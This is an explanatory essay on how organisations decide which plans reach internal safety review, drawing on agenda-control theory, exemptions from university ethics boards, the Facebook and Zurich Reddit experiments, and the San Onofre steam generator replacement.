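# Who decides which decisions reach an internal safety review

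## What it means to decide what gets reviewed

In an internal safety review, an organisation examines its own plans, usually before carrying them out. Universities and hospitals run such reviews for research on human subjects, nuclear plants for changes to their equipment, and technology companies for new products, including artificial intelligence (AI) models. Some reviewers can stop a plan, while others can only advise against it. Both can assess only the plans that reach them, so someone has to decide which plans they review.

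In 2022 Microsoft tested GPT-4, a language model made by its partner OpenAI, on users in India before the companies' joint Deployment Safety Board had approved it. The board's members could not affect a test that began without them, however careful they were. In the same year Axon, the maker of the Taser stun gun, announced a Taser-carrying drone for schools, although its ethics board had not reviewed the drone.

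A *review body* is a committee, board or officer that examines decisions for safety or ethics, before or after they take effect. A *trigger* is a rule or event that requires a decision to be reviewed, such as a company rule that every new model must go before a safety board. Someone then has to judge whether the rule applies, for instance by deciding whether a model is new or an update to an old one. That judgment is the *screening decision*, and it usually leaves less of a record than the review itself. It can end in a *referral*, which sends the decision to the review body, or an *exemption*, a ruling that the decision needs no review or less than a full one. *Routing around* a review body means carrying out a decision without the review that the organisation's own rules or promises require. Someone who grants an exemption claims to be applying the rules, but a generous enough exemption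 has the same effect as ignoring them.

AI companies set many review triggers in a *frontier safety framework*, a developer's published policy on testing its most capable models and what it must do in response to the results. A typical framework lists dangerous abilities, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and sets a level for each at which the developer must strengthen its safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each publish one.

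### Four separate choices

A company's decision about what gets reviewed has at least four parts, and different people can control each one: writing the trigger for a review, applying it, setting what happens if nobody refers a matter, and calling a matter in for review.

The directors of an imaginary company adopt a rule that any "substantial" change to a product must go to the safety board. This rule is a trigger written inside the company. A trigger written by an outside party, such as a legislature or regulator, is an *external trigger*. The word "substantial" leaves most real cases open to interpretation, and the person interpreting it may be the head of the product team, with a release due next month. A trigger is *self-applied* when the organisation or person under review judges whether it applies, whoever wrote it. A trigger can therefore be both external and self-applied, so the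 effect of a strict statute may depend in practice on the engineer who fills in a form.

An *automatic trigger* avoids this because a date, a measurement or an event starts the review without anyone's judgment. For example, a review might happen every six months, or whenever training a model uses more than a fixed amount of computation. Whoever picks the number beforehand still exercises discretion, and so, to some extent, does whoever does the measuring.

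If the head of the product team sends nothing to the board, one company releases the product on schedule, while another holds it until the board has signed. The two companies may have the same rule and the same kind of person reading it. But in the first, sending nothing has the same effect as getting approval, so a manager who forgets to file the form misses the launch date only in the second.

Finally, the board may have a *call-in power*, which lets it review a matter that nobody referred to it. Members can use this power only on releases they have heard of. It also weakens with time, because once customers have the product, a review can recommend withdrawal, but that is harder to obtain than delay.

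### Control of the agenda

Political scientists have studied this kind of control for decades, mostly in town halls and legislatures. Much of the early research on who governed American cities looked at disputes that had come to a decision and asked who got their way. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected in 1962 that power has a second face. People also exercise power when they shape a community's values, myths and procedures so that only "safe" issues come up for public decision. Researchers who only count who won each vote will miss this, which Bachrach and Baratz called "nondecision-making".

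Debnam's *Nondecisions and Power* criticized the idea, arguing that it points to areas researchers might have neglected but is not a useful analytic tool, and that ordinary analysis of decisions could do everything the concept is meant to do. The criticism is strong in city politics, where countless issues never arise and it is hard to tell which ones somebody suppressed. Safety review is an easier case because a rule sets out what should reach the review, and screening is itself a decision, with an author and a date, that an investigator can examine if someone kept a record of it.

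Romer and Rosenthal (1978) gave a more exact account of agenda control in *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo*. In their model, an official called the "setter" wants the largest budget that voters will accept. Only the setter can make a proposal. Voters can only accept or reject it, and if they reject it, a fallback that the law has fixed in advance takes effect.

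Suppose, with invented numbers, that the voter in the middle wants a school budget of 60 and dislikes an overshoot as much as an equal shortfall. If a failed vote leaves the schools with 20, rejection leaves the budget 40 below what the voter wants. A proposal of 100 is 40 above, so it passes (the model assumes that an indifferent voter says yes). With rival proposals on the ballot, the voter could have held out for 60. The most the setter can get is 80 if the fallback is 40, and 120 if it is zero. If the fallback is already 60 or more, no larger budget can win a majority, so the fallback stands. In Romer and Rosenthal's terms, the fallback is a threat, and the worse it is, the more the setter gains from being the only one who can propose.

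Oregon's school districts later provided a test. Before 1987, a district that lost its budget vote often fell back to a budget of zero or very little. From 1987 to 1990, a "safety net" guaranteed at least the previous year's spending in cash terms. Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal found in *The twilight of the setter* that the change sharply limited the setter's ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the fallback. The setters still had a monopoly on proposals, but it was weaker because rejecting a budget now had milder consequences.

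That protection may be weaker where the setter can make repeated proposals. Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023), in *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, model a setter who makes a series of proposals, each tailored to the policy left in place by the previous vote. Although the voters anticipate later proposals and the setter cannot commit to them in advance, she gets her favourite outcome in every equilibrium, whatever the starting point. The result requires a condition on preferences, "manipulability", so it does not apply to every committee. The condition holds where there are many possible policies to choose among, as in the division of a sum of money.

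Legislative committees are closer to screening because they control whether a bill comes to a vote at all. In *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power*, Shepsle and Weingast (1987) build on Arthur Denzau and Robert Mackay's 1983 argument about why a committee might hold back a bill it would like to see passed. Suppose the law sets some figure at 50, the committee would prefer 55, and the majority of the chamber wants 80. Both the committee and the majority would rather have 55 than 50. But if the committee reports a bill for 55, members can amend it on the floor to 80, which is far worse for the committee than leaving the law alone. So the committee holds the bill back, and the figure stays at 50. Shepsle and Weingast conclude that the power to decide whether a bill reaches the floor is defensive by itself, because a committee can use it to prevent change but not to obtain the change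 it wants.

Safety reviews work the opposite way. Keeping a bill off the agenda leaves things as they are, but a product kept out of review usually goes ahead. The product manager who makes the screening decision can therefore get a product launched by not referring it, whereas no congressional committee can change the law by withholding a bill. In terms of the budget model, the setter already wants the fallback and has no reason to make the voters an offer. This reversal disappears where a launch requires approval, because an unreferred product then stays in the laboratory and the people who want it launched have a strong reason to refer it. Even then, people can dispute which products need approval, and whoever settles that question regains the advantage.

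Congress also has something like a call-in power. If 218 members of the House of Representatives sign a discharge petition, they can take a bill away from the committee holding it. Members seldom do this, and Shepsle and Weingast report that the bills extracted this way almost never became law. Their explanation is that a hostile committee may get another chance to influence the bill at the end. When the House and Senate pass different versions of a bill, a conference of delegates from both chambers settles the final text, and in the conferences of 1981 to 1983 nearly all the delegates came from the committees concerned.

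Jackman (2016), writing about a Senate immigration bill that the House had not taken up, considers the petition more effective. As long as the threat to withdraw a bill from committee is credible, the majority of the chamber gains power over the majority party's leaders even if no one files a petition, though the shift is hard to observe directly. Both accounts predict that members will rarely use the power, so we can't tell which is right by counting how often they do. For a safety board, it is more informative to know whether the launch has to wait for the board's answer after a call-in, or whether the company hears the board out and then decides for itself.

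### Patrols and alarms

A board with a call-in power still has to find out which decisions to call in. *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (McCubbins and Schwartz, 1984) distinguishes two ways Congress can oversee government agencies. In "police patrol" oversight, Congress examines a sample of an agency's work on its own initiative, looking for violations. In "fire alarm" oversight, it sets up procedures through which citizens and interest groups can complain, and it acts when they do. McCubbins and Schwartz argued that patrols were scarce because alarms were more efficient, since other people gather the information, and not because Congress neglected its duty, as critics had claimed. They added that the prospect of an alarm may itself deter violations.

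How reassuring this is depends on who is in a position to raise the alarm. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) reviews two weaknesses that later work identified. One is bias, as when students complain to the professor if a teaching assistant marks them too low but never if the mark is too high. The other is crying wolf. A lower-court judge can alert the Supreme Court to a bad ruling by dissenting, but a judge with extreme views will dissent so often that the higher court stops paying attention.

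Complaints push a company to narrow its criteria for review, until something goes visibly wrong. A team that has to send a harmless product through a long review will complain about the delay, but the people whom an unreviewed dangerous product might hurt do not know that the company exempted it. An employee who knows of the exemption can raise the alarm earlier, if the company has given employees a way to reach the board and they trust it.

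Complaints can also be too crude for the subject. *Delegation and the Regulation of Risk* argues that regulatory agencies' decisions become biased and inconsistent when the signals their political overseers rely on are coarse relative to the complexity of what the agencies regulate. A complaint that a chatbot was rude is easy to make and understand, but few users are in a position to report that a model's ability in virology has crossed some level.

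*Learning from Oversight* (Lupia and McCubbins, 1994) describes a scholarly dispute about legislators who delegate to expert officials. Some scholars assume that the officials will use their knowledge to mislead the legislators, and conclude that delegation amounts to abdication. Others point to the amount of oversight and assume that it is enough. A safety board delegates in the same way when it leaves screening to the product team, whose members know the product best and have the most to gain from an exemption.

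### What a referral is worth

The share of hazardous decisions that reach review can matter more than the quality of the review. Suppose a company makes 10 hazardous decisions a year, 40% of them reach its reviewers, and the reviewers stop 90% of the ones they see. They stop 3.6 a year on average. Perfect reviewers would raise that to 4, while doubling the referral rate to 80% with the same reviewers would raise it to 7.2.

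The number of hazards stopped is the total number multiplied by the share referred and by the share of those that reviewers catch, so the same proportional improvement in either share stops the same number. But a referral rate of 40% has much more room to improve than a catch rate of 90%. If the two rates were swapped, the company should spend its money on better reviewers. This calculation also treats all hazards as equally bad. If screeners reliably refer the worst four out of ten, the review prevents more than 36% of the potential harm. It prevents less if the most dangerous projects are also the ones whose managers most dread a delay.

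If every decision were referred, the catch rate would fall below 90%, because reviewers' time is limited and they would have less of it for each decision. Suppose the 10 hazardous decisions are among 1,000 ordinary ones, 1,010 in all, and reviewers have 2,020 hours a year. They could spend 20 hours on each of 101 decisions or two hours on each of the 1,010. Reviewing everything would catch more than the original 3.6 hazards only if a two-hour review caught more than 36% of them. To do better than a good screener, who includes 8 of the 10 hazards in the 101 decisions referred, it would have to catch more than 72%.

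Scholars of government have reached similar conclusions without the arithmetic. Romer and Rosenthal considered a 1970s proposal to make Congress review every federal programme from zero at least every five years, and warned that overloaded committees might become lax about spending that nobody would let lapse. Dayton and Watney (2025), in *Making the rules of the House*, say that unworkable bills would overwhelm the House without its Rules Committee, which decides what reaches the floor and on what terms, but that the committee becomes a problem when it acts as a roadblock. Prendergast (2003), in *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency*, argues that investigators do and should direct costly investigations of officials' work to cases where some signal suggests a mistake, rather than choosing cases at random.

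This is a sound case for selective triggers, but a weaker one for letting the product team do the selecting. It depends on the quality of the signal, which a review body cannot judge from its own caseload. Because its members cannot count the hazards that were never referred to them, they do not know whether their referral rate is 40% or 80%.

They could learn something by checking the exempted decisions, but it would take time. In the example, 909 decisions were not referred, 6 of them hazardous. Fully reviewing a random tenth would take about 1,800 hours, most of the review time available for the year, and would still have a better than even chance of including none of the six. If the reasons for each exemption were written down, reading them and looking further into the doubtful ones would take much less time, about 450 hours at half an hour per exemption.

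## Who rules that a study is exempt from an ethics board

For about half a century, American universities and hospitals have used published federal rules to decide which research on people needs an ethics review. A committee called an *institutional review board* (IRB) does the reviewing. It can approve a study, require changes or reject it, and research that needs its approval may not start without it. Many institutions run their own board, while others rely on one run by an outside organisation.

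The federal government wrote the rules for which studies need ethics board review. It first issued regulations in 1974, and in 1991 fifteen departments and agencies adopted a shared text, known as the Common Rule. They revised it in 2017, and the Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017) gives the new text and their reasons. Institutions mostly apply the rules themselves, in quite different ways.

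### Four questions before the review

The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), part of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), publishes *Human Subject Regulations Decision Charts* for working out whether a study must go to an institutional review board (IRB). The first question in the charts is whether the activity is research. *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021), in the Code of Federal Regulations, defines research as a systematic investigation designed to produce or contribute to "generalizable knowledge". The definition excludes journalism, oral history and public health surveillance. A hospital that tracks infections on its wards to improve its cleaning is usually not doing research in this sense, but one that tracks the same infections to test a theory usually is. The answer depends on the project's purpose, which the person planning it knows best.

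The next question is whether the research involves human subjects. A human subject is a living person whom the investigator intervenes or interacts with to get information or tissue samples, or whose identifiable private information or samples the investigator uses. A historian reading the letters of dead people has no human subjects, and neither does an economist whose data nobody can trace to individuals.

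The rule covers research that a participating federal agency conducts, supports or otherwise regulates, and it binds the institutions "engaged" in that research. Under OHRP's 2008 guidance, an institution is engaged, roughly, when its staff deal with the subjects for the purposes of the study, obtain identifiable private information about them or seek their consent. A university is not engaged if its professor only helps to write up the results. Before the 2017 revision, an institution could also tick a box on a federal form to promise that it would follow the rule in all its research, whoever funded it, but the agencies abolished the box. Institutions may still apply the rule to all their research as their own policy, but OHRP does not oversee the research they add.

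The fourth question, whether a study is exempt, applies only to studies that have passed these three. Section 46.104 of the regulation lists eight exemptions, and a study qualifies only if all its work with human subjects falls within them.

| Exemption | What it covers | Limited IRB review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Normal educational practices in ordinary educational settings | No |
| 2 | Educational tests, surveys, interviews and observation of public behaviour | Only if subjects are identifiable and disclosure could harm them |
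| 3 | Brief, harmless behavioural interventions with adults who agree beforehand | Only if subjects are identifiable and disclosure could harm them |
| 4 | Reuse of existing information or samples under conditions that make consent unnecessary | No |
| 5 | Federal studies of public benefit and service programmes | No |
| 6 | Taste tests and studies of food quality | No |
| 7 | Storing identifiable information or samples for later research, with the subjects' broad consent | Always |
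| 8 | Later research on such information or samples, within that consent | Always |

*Limited IRB review* is narrower than ordinary review. For surveys and behavioural interventions, the board checks only whether the researchers have adequate arrangements for privacy and confidentiality. For the two exemptions that rest on broad consent (consent to future studies not yet specified), it also checks matters of consent. A study that receives limited review is still exempt, so screening and review are not fully separate.

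Suppose a psychologist surveys college students about their drug use. If she records the answers so that nobody can readily trace them to a student, the survey is exempt outright. If she keeps names, a leak could damage the students, so the survey is exempt only once an IRB has checked her safeguards. If some of the students are legally children, the survey exemption doesn't apply and she needs ordinary IRB review. The outcome depends on a few facts, and she supplies all of them.

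### Who may declare a study exempt

The regulation does not specify who decides whether a study is exempt. In advice published by HHS, OHRP accepts that an institution may let investigators decide alone, provided their decisions are accurate and nonexempt studies reach an IRB. But OHRP recommends against giving investigators this authority over their own research because of the potential conflict of interest. An investigator who finds her own survey exempt can usually begin sooner. OHRP also observes that investigators may not know the regulations in detail.

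OHRP's advice allows a compromise in which an institution writes a checklist of yes-or-no questions, with certain answers clearly leading to an exemption. The researcher could then begin the study as soon as she files the checklist, without anyone reading it first. OHRP judges such a procedure by whether it produces correct rulings. It also recommends that institutions name the people responsible for exemptions and record which exemption applies to each study, so that auditors can check the rulings.

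Institutions differ in how much of this decision they leave to investigators. Under *Guidance on Exempt Research Determination* (2014) from VHA, the agency that runs hospitals for American veterans, investigators could not make the ruling themselves and every request went to the IRB. At the University of Oregon, investigators first assess their own studies and the compliance office then verifies the result. The university's *Exempt Review Changes* cites OHRP's recommendation as the reason. Iowa State University's *Exempt Review Wizard* (2024) is an online form that rules on a limited set of exemptions. Teams with a conflict of interest related to the research cannot use it, and its guidance warns that the ruling can be correct only if every answer is accurate. The University of California, Irvine has a "self-determination" process. Agapito, Ng and colleagues report in *Neuropsychiatric complications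 and associated management in adolescent and young adult cancer survivors* that they used it for a study of existing health records with the identifying details removed, and so did not seek ethical approval.

If nobody refers a study, it normally goes ahead. The main obstacle is a condition on federal funding. Institutions must certify that an IRB has approved any nonexempt research a federal agency supports, but exempt studies need no certificate. The agency head has something like a call-in power, with the final judgment on whether the rule covers a particular activity. HHS can therefore overrule an exemption in research it funds, but it may never learn of the exemption, because the revised rule does not require institutions to document their exemption rulings.

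### The complaint that boards see too much

Many researchers object that institutional review boards (IRBs) spend their time on harmless work. Loe, Winkelman and Robertson (2016), in *An Assessment of the Human Subjects Protection Review Process for Exempt Research*, examined the policies of the 50 research institutions with the most funding from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). They described "over-compliance", in which institutions put exempt studies through the process meant for nonexempt ones. *Reimagining Human Research Protections for 21st Century Science* similarly argues that the exempt category suits the vast majority of social and behavioural studies, and that institutions delay research by using it too little.

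An institution has reasons to send too many studies to the board. If it refers a harmless survey, the researcher loses some weeks, but a wrong exemption can bring the institution trouble with a federal regulator. This caution may also harm research subjects, because boards have limited hours for review. Hurley and Avrakotos recount in *Unpacking the NPRM* that HHS itself worried in 2015 that reviewing some surveys and interviews could distract boards from the social research that does raise ethical problems.

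Some institutions have tried to relieve the pressure on ethics boards by letting staff decide whether a project is research. In 2012, one IRB introduced a form on which staff could certify that a project was quality improvement and not research. *Self-Certification Tool Formalizes Process to Decide Between QI and Research*, published by *Clinician.com*, describes a stunning drop in formal submissions. The board may previously have been reviewing projects that didn't need review, or some real research may have stopped reaching it. Only a check of the self-certified projects could distinguish between these explanations.

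### The decision tool that the agencies proposed and dropped

In September 2015 the federal agencies proposed a regulation on who could grant an exemption. Under the proposal, an institution could give the decision to someone who knew the exemptions and had enough information about the study, or it could let people use an online tool built by a federal agency. The user would answer questions about the study, and the tool would determine whether it was exempt. If the answers were accurate, the agencies would presume the result correct, which gave the institution a "safe harbor". In general, the agencies did not expect investigators to rule on their own studies without the tool. They also proposed that institutions keep a record of every exemption, with the names of the study and the investigator and the category applied.

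About 280 comments arrived, split roughly evenly for and against the proposal. A large majority of commenters felt unable to judge it properly because the agencies had not produced the tool. Supporters expected the tool to shorten the wait for a ruling, which some of them said was long. Opponents doubted that a form could replace a conversation with an IRB officer, since the categories were subtle enough to trouble experienced staff. Some expected investigators to enter misleading answers to get the ruling they wanted, though others replied that investigators could already mislead a board on paper. Hurley and Avrakotos quote Celia Fisher, who directs an ethics centre at Fordham University, as arguing that if institutions relied on researchers with little training in research ethics, the burden would fall on the people those researchers studied.

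The final rule of January 2017 did not adopt the proposal. In the Federal Register notice, the agencies said they still thought a well-designed and validated tool could be useful, and they promised to ask for public comment on any tool they developed. But they also dropped the proposed requirement to keep records of exemption rulings, even though it did not depend on the tool. Institutions remained free to choose who makes those rulings.

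### How often the rulings are right

While the agencies were drafting, the Federal Demonstration Partnership was already testing a "wizard" tool that closely followed OHRP's flow charts. The Partnership is a cooperative of 10 federal agencies and 154 institutions that receive federal research money. Its pilot ran from 2014 to 2017, and ten universities volunteered and supplied 542 cases. Each case went through the wizard, and the university's IRB reviewed it independently. Investigators took less than 15 minutes on average to answer the wizard's questions.

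The Association for Psychological Science's *Using an Automated Wizard to Process Minimal-Risk Research* reports the developers' results from 542 cases. The wizard ruled on 264 of them, and the IRB agreed with 81% of those rulings. It flagged most of the remaining cases. Roughly 30% of all cases raised a concern that might need closer review, such as subjects who were children or an instructor studying her own students. Another 120 contained odd answers suggesting that the investigator had trouble with the terms "research" or "human subjects". Overall, the wizard gave a ruling that matched the IRB's in about four cases out of ten.

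The developers suggested that agreement might have been as high as 94% if they excluded at least 10 mismatches in which a university had applied stricter standards than the federal ones, and up to 23 in which the investigator had misunderstood the exemptions. Excluding the first group is fair if the aim is to test the tool against federal rules, and that alone brings agreement to about 85%. Excluding the second group removes much of what a trial of self-determination is supposed to measure, since investigators who misread the exemptions in a pilot will presumably misread them in ordinary use.

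For safety, the direction of the errors matters more than their number. Wrongly sending a taste test to the board wastes time, but wrongly exempting a study of named drug users could expose them to prosecution. The developers classified the mismatches by cause but didn't report how many went in each direction. They did report that the wizard did not screen well enough for sensitive information, such as criminal activity or substance abuse, in studies that collected potentially identifiable data, a fault that could lead to wrongful exemptions. These are the studies for which exemption 2 requires a limited IRB review.

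They then revised the wizard to send such studies to the IRB, limited it to surveys, interviews, classroom research and the reuse of existing data, and added explanations of the terms that had confused people. Temple University's *IRB Wizard* gave its investigators instructions for a further trial, which again compared the form's result with a ruling by IRB staff.

Agreement with an IRB is an imperfect standard, because IRBs also make mistakes. *Assessing the Quality and Performance of Institutional Review Boards* checked 313 protocols that IRBs had approved against OHRP's charts. The level of review matched the charts for 97.8% of the 140 full-board protocols, 93.8% of the 113 expedited ones and 75% of the 60 exempt ones. In expedited review, one or more experienced members can decide without a meeting of the board. Ten of the exempt protocols should have had IRB review, four of them by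 the full board.

About one in six of the exempt protocols had needed a review it did not get, although with a sample of 60 the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 28%. Investigators had not made these rulings alone, which suggests that moving the decision to a professional office does not make it reliable. Moving it does remove the conflict of interest, but no published comparison here measures how many wrongful exemptions that prevents. OHRP's advice is based more on the conflict being plausible than on a count of its effects.

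### Facebook and Cornell

The best-known study to go without IRB review in recent years was never considered for exemption. For a week in January 2012, Facebook altered which of their friends' posts 689,003 users saw in their News Feeds. It withheld some posts containing positive words from one group and some containing negative words from another, then counted the emotional words in the users' own posts. People who saw fewer positive posts used fewer positive words and more negative ones, but the differences were at most about one word in a thousand.

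Adam Kramer of Facebook published the results in June 2014 with Jamie Guillory and Jeffrey Hancock, who had worked on the project at Cornell University. Their paper, *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*, appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* and treated users' acceptance of Facebook's data policy as informed consent. Kashmir Hill of *Forbes* soon reported that Facebook had added the word "research" to that policy four months after the experiment.

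No ethics board had approved the Facebook study, though many readers asked how one could have. Cornell explained that Facebook had conducted the research independently and that Hancock had seen only results, never identifiable data about individuals. Its IRB had concluded that he was not directly engaged in human research and that the work needed no review from Cornell. Susan Fiske, the psychologist who edited the paper for PNAS, had told *The Atlantic* that the authors reported approval from their local board, which made the IRB's decision that no review was needed sound like a favourable review.

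Cornell may have ruled correctly even if its researchers helped design the experiment. The university described their part before the analysis as "initial discussions", while the paper credited all three authors with designing the research. Under OHRP's 2008 guidance, advising on a design, without contact with the subjects or access to identifiable data, does not ordinarily make an institution engaged in the research. If the Cornell researchers did no more than that, the university applied the trigger correctly, and an experiment on almost 700,000 people still had no IRB review. James Grimmelmann, a law professor, called this kind of arrangement "IRB laundering", because the company gathers the data outside the rule and the academics then use it without a review.

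The Common Rule did not bind Facebook, which is not a federal agency and ran the experiment without federal support. Grimmelmann and Leslie Meltzer Henry argued, however, that a Maryland statute extended the rule to experiments like this one on people in that state. PNAS also required the papers it published to follow the rule. In July 2014 its editor-in-chief, Inder Verma, issued an expression of concern but did not retract the paper. He accepted that Facebook had no obligation to follow the rule and that the rule did not stop the authors from using the data. He was concerned that Facebook might have collected the data in a way not fully consistent with informed consent and the chance to opt out.

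Michelle Meyer, a bioethicist, defended the study. She argued that an IRB could properly have approved it without ordinary consent because the risk was so small, and with several colleagues she warned in *Nature* that the outcry would push companies to experiment in secret. Academic review can miss such research. Cornell's IRB had a decision to make only because Facebook worked with academics. If the company had used its own staff and published nothing, no university would have had to ask any of the four questions. The company, now called Meta, later set up its own reviews, including an automated screening of product risks and an Oversight Board for content.

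The authors had told PNAS that Facebook ran the experiment for internal purposes. The 2015 proposals used a similar phrase and would have excluded some internal programme improvement from the Common Rule. A few commenters objected that investigators could carry out research under that description with no one checking. The agencies dropped the exclusion, mainly because they thought it would cause confusion. They noted that some improvement work is research and some is not, so someone still has to decide which projects count as research.

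### Zurich and Reddit

A study can also change after review. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used several accounts to post AI-written comments on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people invite others to argue them out of an opinion. The forum's rules prohibited undisclosed AI-generated comments. Some accounts posed as people with relevant experience, including a rape survivor and a Black man critical of the Black Lives Matter movement. For some comments, the researchers first used another language model to guess the recipient's age, sex, ethnicity, location and politics from that person's earlier posts.

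The researchers told the moderators about the experiment afterwards, and the moderators made it public in April 2025. They complained, among other things, that the university's ethics commission had authorised a test of arguments based on values, and that the researchers had later switched to "personalized and fine-tuned arguments" without consulting it again. If that is right, the commission never assessed the profiling of individuals, which many users found the most disturbing part of the design.

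The researchers replied that the commission had approved their study and that they had read every comment before posting it to make sure it was not harmful. They said that telling people about the AI would have made the experiment impossible. They apologised for breaking the forum's rules, but maintained that the persuasive power of language models mattered enough to society to justify breaking them. None of these replies addresses the complaint about the amendment. Reading each comment can keep out an abusive one, but it does not replace an outside opinion on whether to infer strangers' personal characteristics at all.

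The university said its committee had warned in 2024 that this part of the project would be exceptionally challenging, and had asked the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The university also said that such assessments were recommendations with no legal force, and that the researchers were responsible for carrying out the project. After the complaint, it formally warned the lead researcher. The commission told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate, but the researchers decided not to publish. The commission also planned a stricter procedure, including coordinating with online communities before experimenting on them.

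Under American rules, researchers whose study has been approved by an IRB must normally get its approval before making any change, unless they have to act at once to protect subjects from an immediate hazard. The rule is weaker for exempt studies. OHRP advises investigators to consult the institution whenever questions arise about whether a change could end the exemption, and advises institutions to adopt a policy for judging such changes. NIH's *IRB Exempt Submissions Guide* (2026) provides a route for submitting them. In practice, the investigator has to notice that a change might affect the exemption, perhaps in the middle of an experiment that is going well.

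An experiment like Zurich's would probably not have qualified for the exemption for behavioural interventions. That exemption requires subjects to agree in advance, and it allows researchers to deceive them about the nature of the study only if they have agreed to be misled. Under the American procedure, the switch to personalised arguments would therefore have needed an IRB's approval. If the researchers had returned to the Zurich committee, it would have issued another recommendation, and they had already not followed its advice to comply with the platform's rules.

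## San Onofre: a federal test that the plant applied to itself

Nuclear plants, like studies, change after approval. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects American reactors, approves each plant based on a safety analysis report, which describes the equipment and explains why it can run safely. Over the decades, the operator replaces pumps, rewrites procedures and updates calculations. Section 50.59 of the federal nuclear regulations lets the operator make such changes without asking the NRC, unless a change meets one of the listed criteria. These criteria are an external trigger, like the thresholds that some recent laws set for AI models, but the operator decides whether its own change meets them.

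### The eight criteria and the step before them

The rule dates from 1962. Until the NRC rewrote it in 1999, operators had to ask whether a change involved an "unreviewed safety question", as the Federal Register (1999) recounts. The current text, in eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments*, requires a licence amendment before any change to the technical specifications, the operating limits attached to the licence. It also requires one if a change would:

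1. make an accident analysed in the safety report more than minimally more frequent;
2. make a malfunction of safety equipment more than minimally more likely;
3. make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse;
4. make the consequences of such a malfunction more than minimally worse;
5. create the possibility of a type of accident that the report does not analyse;
6. create the possibility of a malfunction with a result that the report does not analyse;
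7. exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material, such as the metal casing of the fuel;
8. depart from a calculation method that the report uses to show that the plant is safe.

The regulation gives no number for "minimal". The operator needs an amendment to replace one calculation method with another, unless the NRC has already approved the new method for the "intended application".

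The operator screens out most changes before they are evaluated against these eight criteria. It asks whether the change affects what a piece of equipment is designed to do, how it does it, or a calculation showing that it will. The Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's policy organisation, wrote the guidance for this step, and the NRC endorsed it in 2000. Under that guidance, only a change with an *adverse* effect needs a written evaluation. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC Inspector General Report on San Onofre failure and CFR50.59* (2014) gives national averages of about 475 screenings and about five evaluations per reactor each year, so roughly 99 in 100 screenings end without an evaluation.

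The operator must write down why each change it evaluates needs no amendment. It keeps records of changes to the plant until the licence ends, and at least every 24 months it sends the NRC a brief description of its changes and a summary of each evaluation. NRC staff do not read the rule as requiring a record of a change that the operator screened out, although industry guidance recommends keeping one.

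If the operator needs an amendment, NRC staff must review the change and write their own safety evaluation before it can go ahead. The NRC must also publish the request, and members of the public can ask for a hearing. An operator that decides it needs no amendment can therefore make the change without the staff's review and without giving the plant's opponents this chance to ask for a hearing.

### New steam generators

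Southern California Edison ran two reactors at the San Onofre plant, on the coast between Los Angeles and San Diego. They had started up in 1983 and 1984. Each had two steam generators, which are heat exchangers about 20 metres tall. Hot radioactive water from the reactor flows through thousands of thin tubes in each generator and boils the clean water around them, making steam that drives the turbines. Only the tube walls separate the radioactive water from the steam.

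By 2004 the old generators were wearing out, and Edison hired Mitsubishi Heavy Industries to build four new ones in a project expected to cost about $680 million. In June 2006 Edison told the NRC that it would install them under section 50.59. The new generators had the same height and upper diameter as the old ones, but each weighed 23.6 tons more and had 9,727 tubes instead of 9,350. The tubes were made of a different alloy, and the bars meant to stop them vibrating had a new design.

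Edison decided that two parts of the project needed licence amendments because they changed the technical specifications: the criteria for inspecting and repairing tubes, and the peak pressure expected inside the containment building after an accident. It screened everything else itself. Only three items, all changes in calculation methods, went on to evaluation. One was a switch between structural analysis programs, from ANSYS to ABAQUS. Edison marked the first seven criteria "not applicable", answered "no" to the eighth, and concluded that it could install the generators without further approval. Edison had found nothing adverse in the physical differences during screening, so it never evaluated the extra tubes or the new supports against the criteria on accidents and malfunctions.

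Edison installed the generators in the Unit 2 reactor in 2009 and 2010 and in the Unit 3 reactor in 2010 and 2011. On 31 January 2012, after about 11 months of operation, a tube in Unit 3 began to leak and the operators shut the reactor down. Edison estimated the dose to a member of the public at 0.00005 millirem, one two-millionth of the annual limit, according to the NRC staff's account of the episode, *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015).

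The damage inside the generators was more serious. More than 100 tubes in Unit 3 had been rubbing against one another, and eight failed pressure tests, which meant they could have burst in some accidents. In Unit 2, already shut for refuelling, Edison found two tubes with similar wear and others worn by the bars that held them. Mitsubishi's computer model had miscalculated the flow of steam and water around the tubes. The actual flow made the tubes vibrate in a direction that the supports did not control.

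Edison agreed not to restart either reactor until the NRC was satisfied. In October 2012 it proposed running Unit 2 at no more than 70% power for 150 days before inspecting the tubes again. Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, argued that approving this plan would amount to amending the licence, which would entitle the public to a hearing. A panel of the NRC's licensing judges agreed in May 2013. On 7 June Edison announced that it would close both reactors for good, and the commissioners later set the panel's ruling aside as moot.

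### Was the screening wrong under the rule?

Edison maintained that it had followed the rule. In a response carried in Electricity Forum's *Southern California Edison receives nuclear inspection report*, it cited the special inspection team that the NRC sent after the leak. In July 2012, the team had concluded that Edison reviewed the design changes as section 50.59 required, and that such changes were common in replacement generators. A month earlier, Friends of the Earth had petitioned the NRC to make Edison apply for an amendment covering the new generators. Senator Barbara Boxer also asked how the agency would determine whether Edison had needed one, and the NRC (2012) replied that the inspection team was re-examining the question.

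The team had questioned two of Edison's changes of method, including the switch to ABAQUS, but the NRC Office of the Inspector General found that the team never documented an answer. Follow-up inspectors cited Edison only for a minor record-keeping violation. They decided that ABAQUS would not have required a license amendment because other plants had used it for "similar" calculations, but the rule refers to the "intended" application. One inspector defended the comparison by saying that "tubes are tubes and metal is metal", then conceded that the inspection plan was "probably flawed" because nobody had looked for explicit approval.

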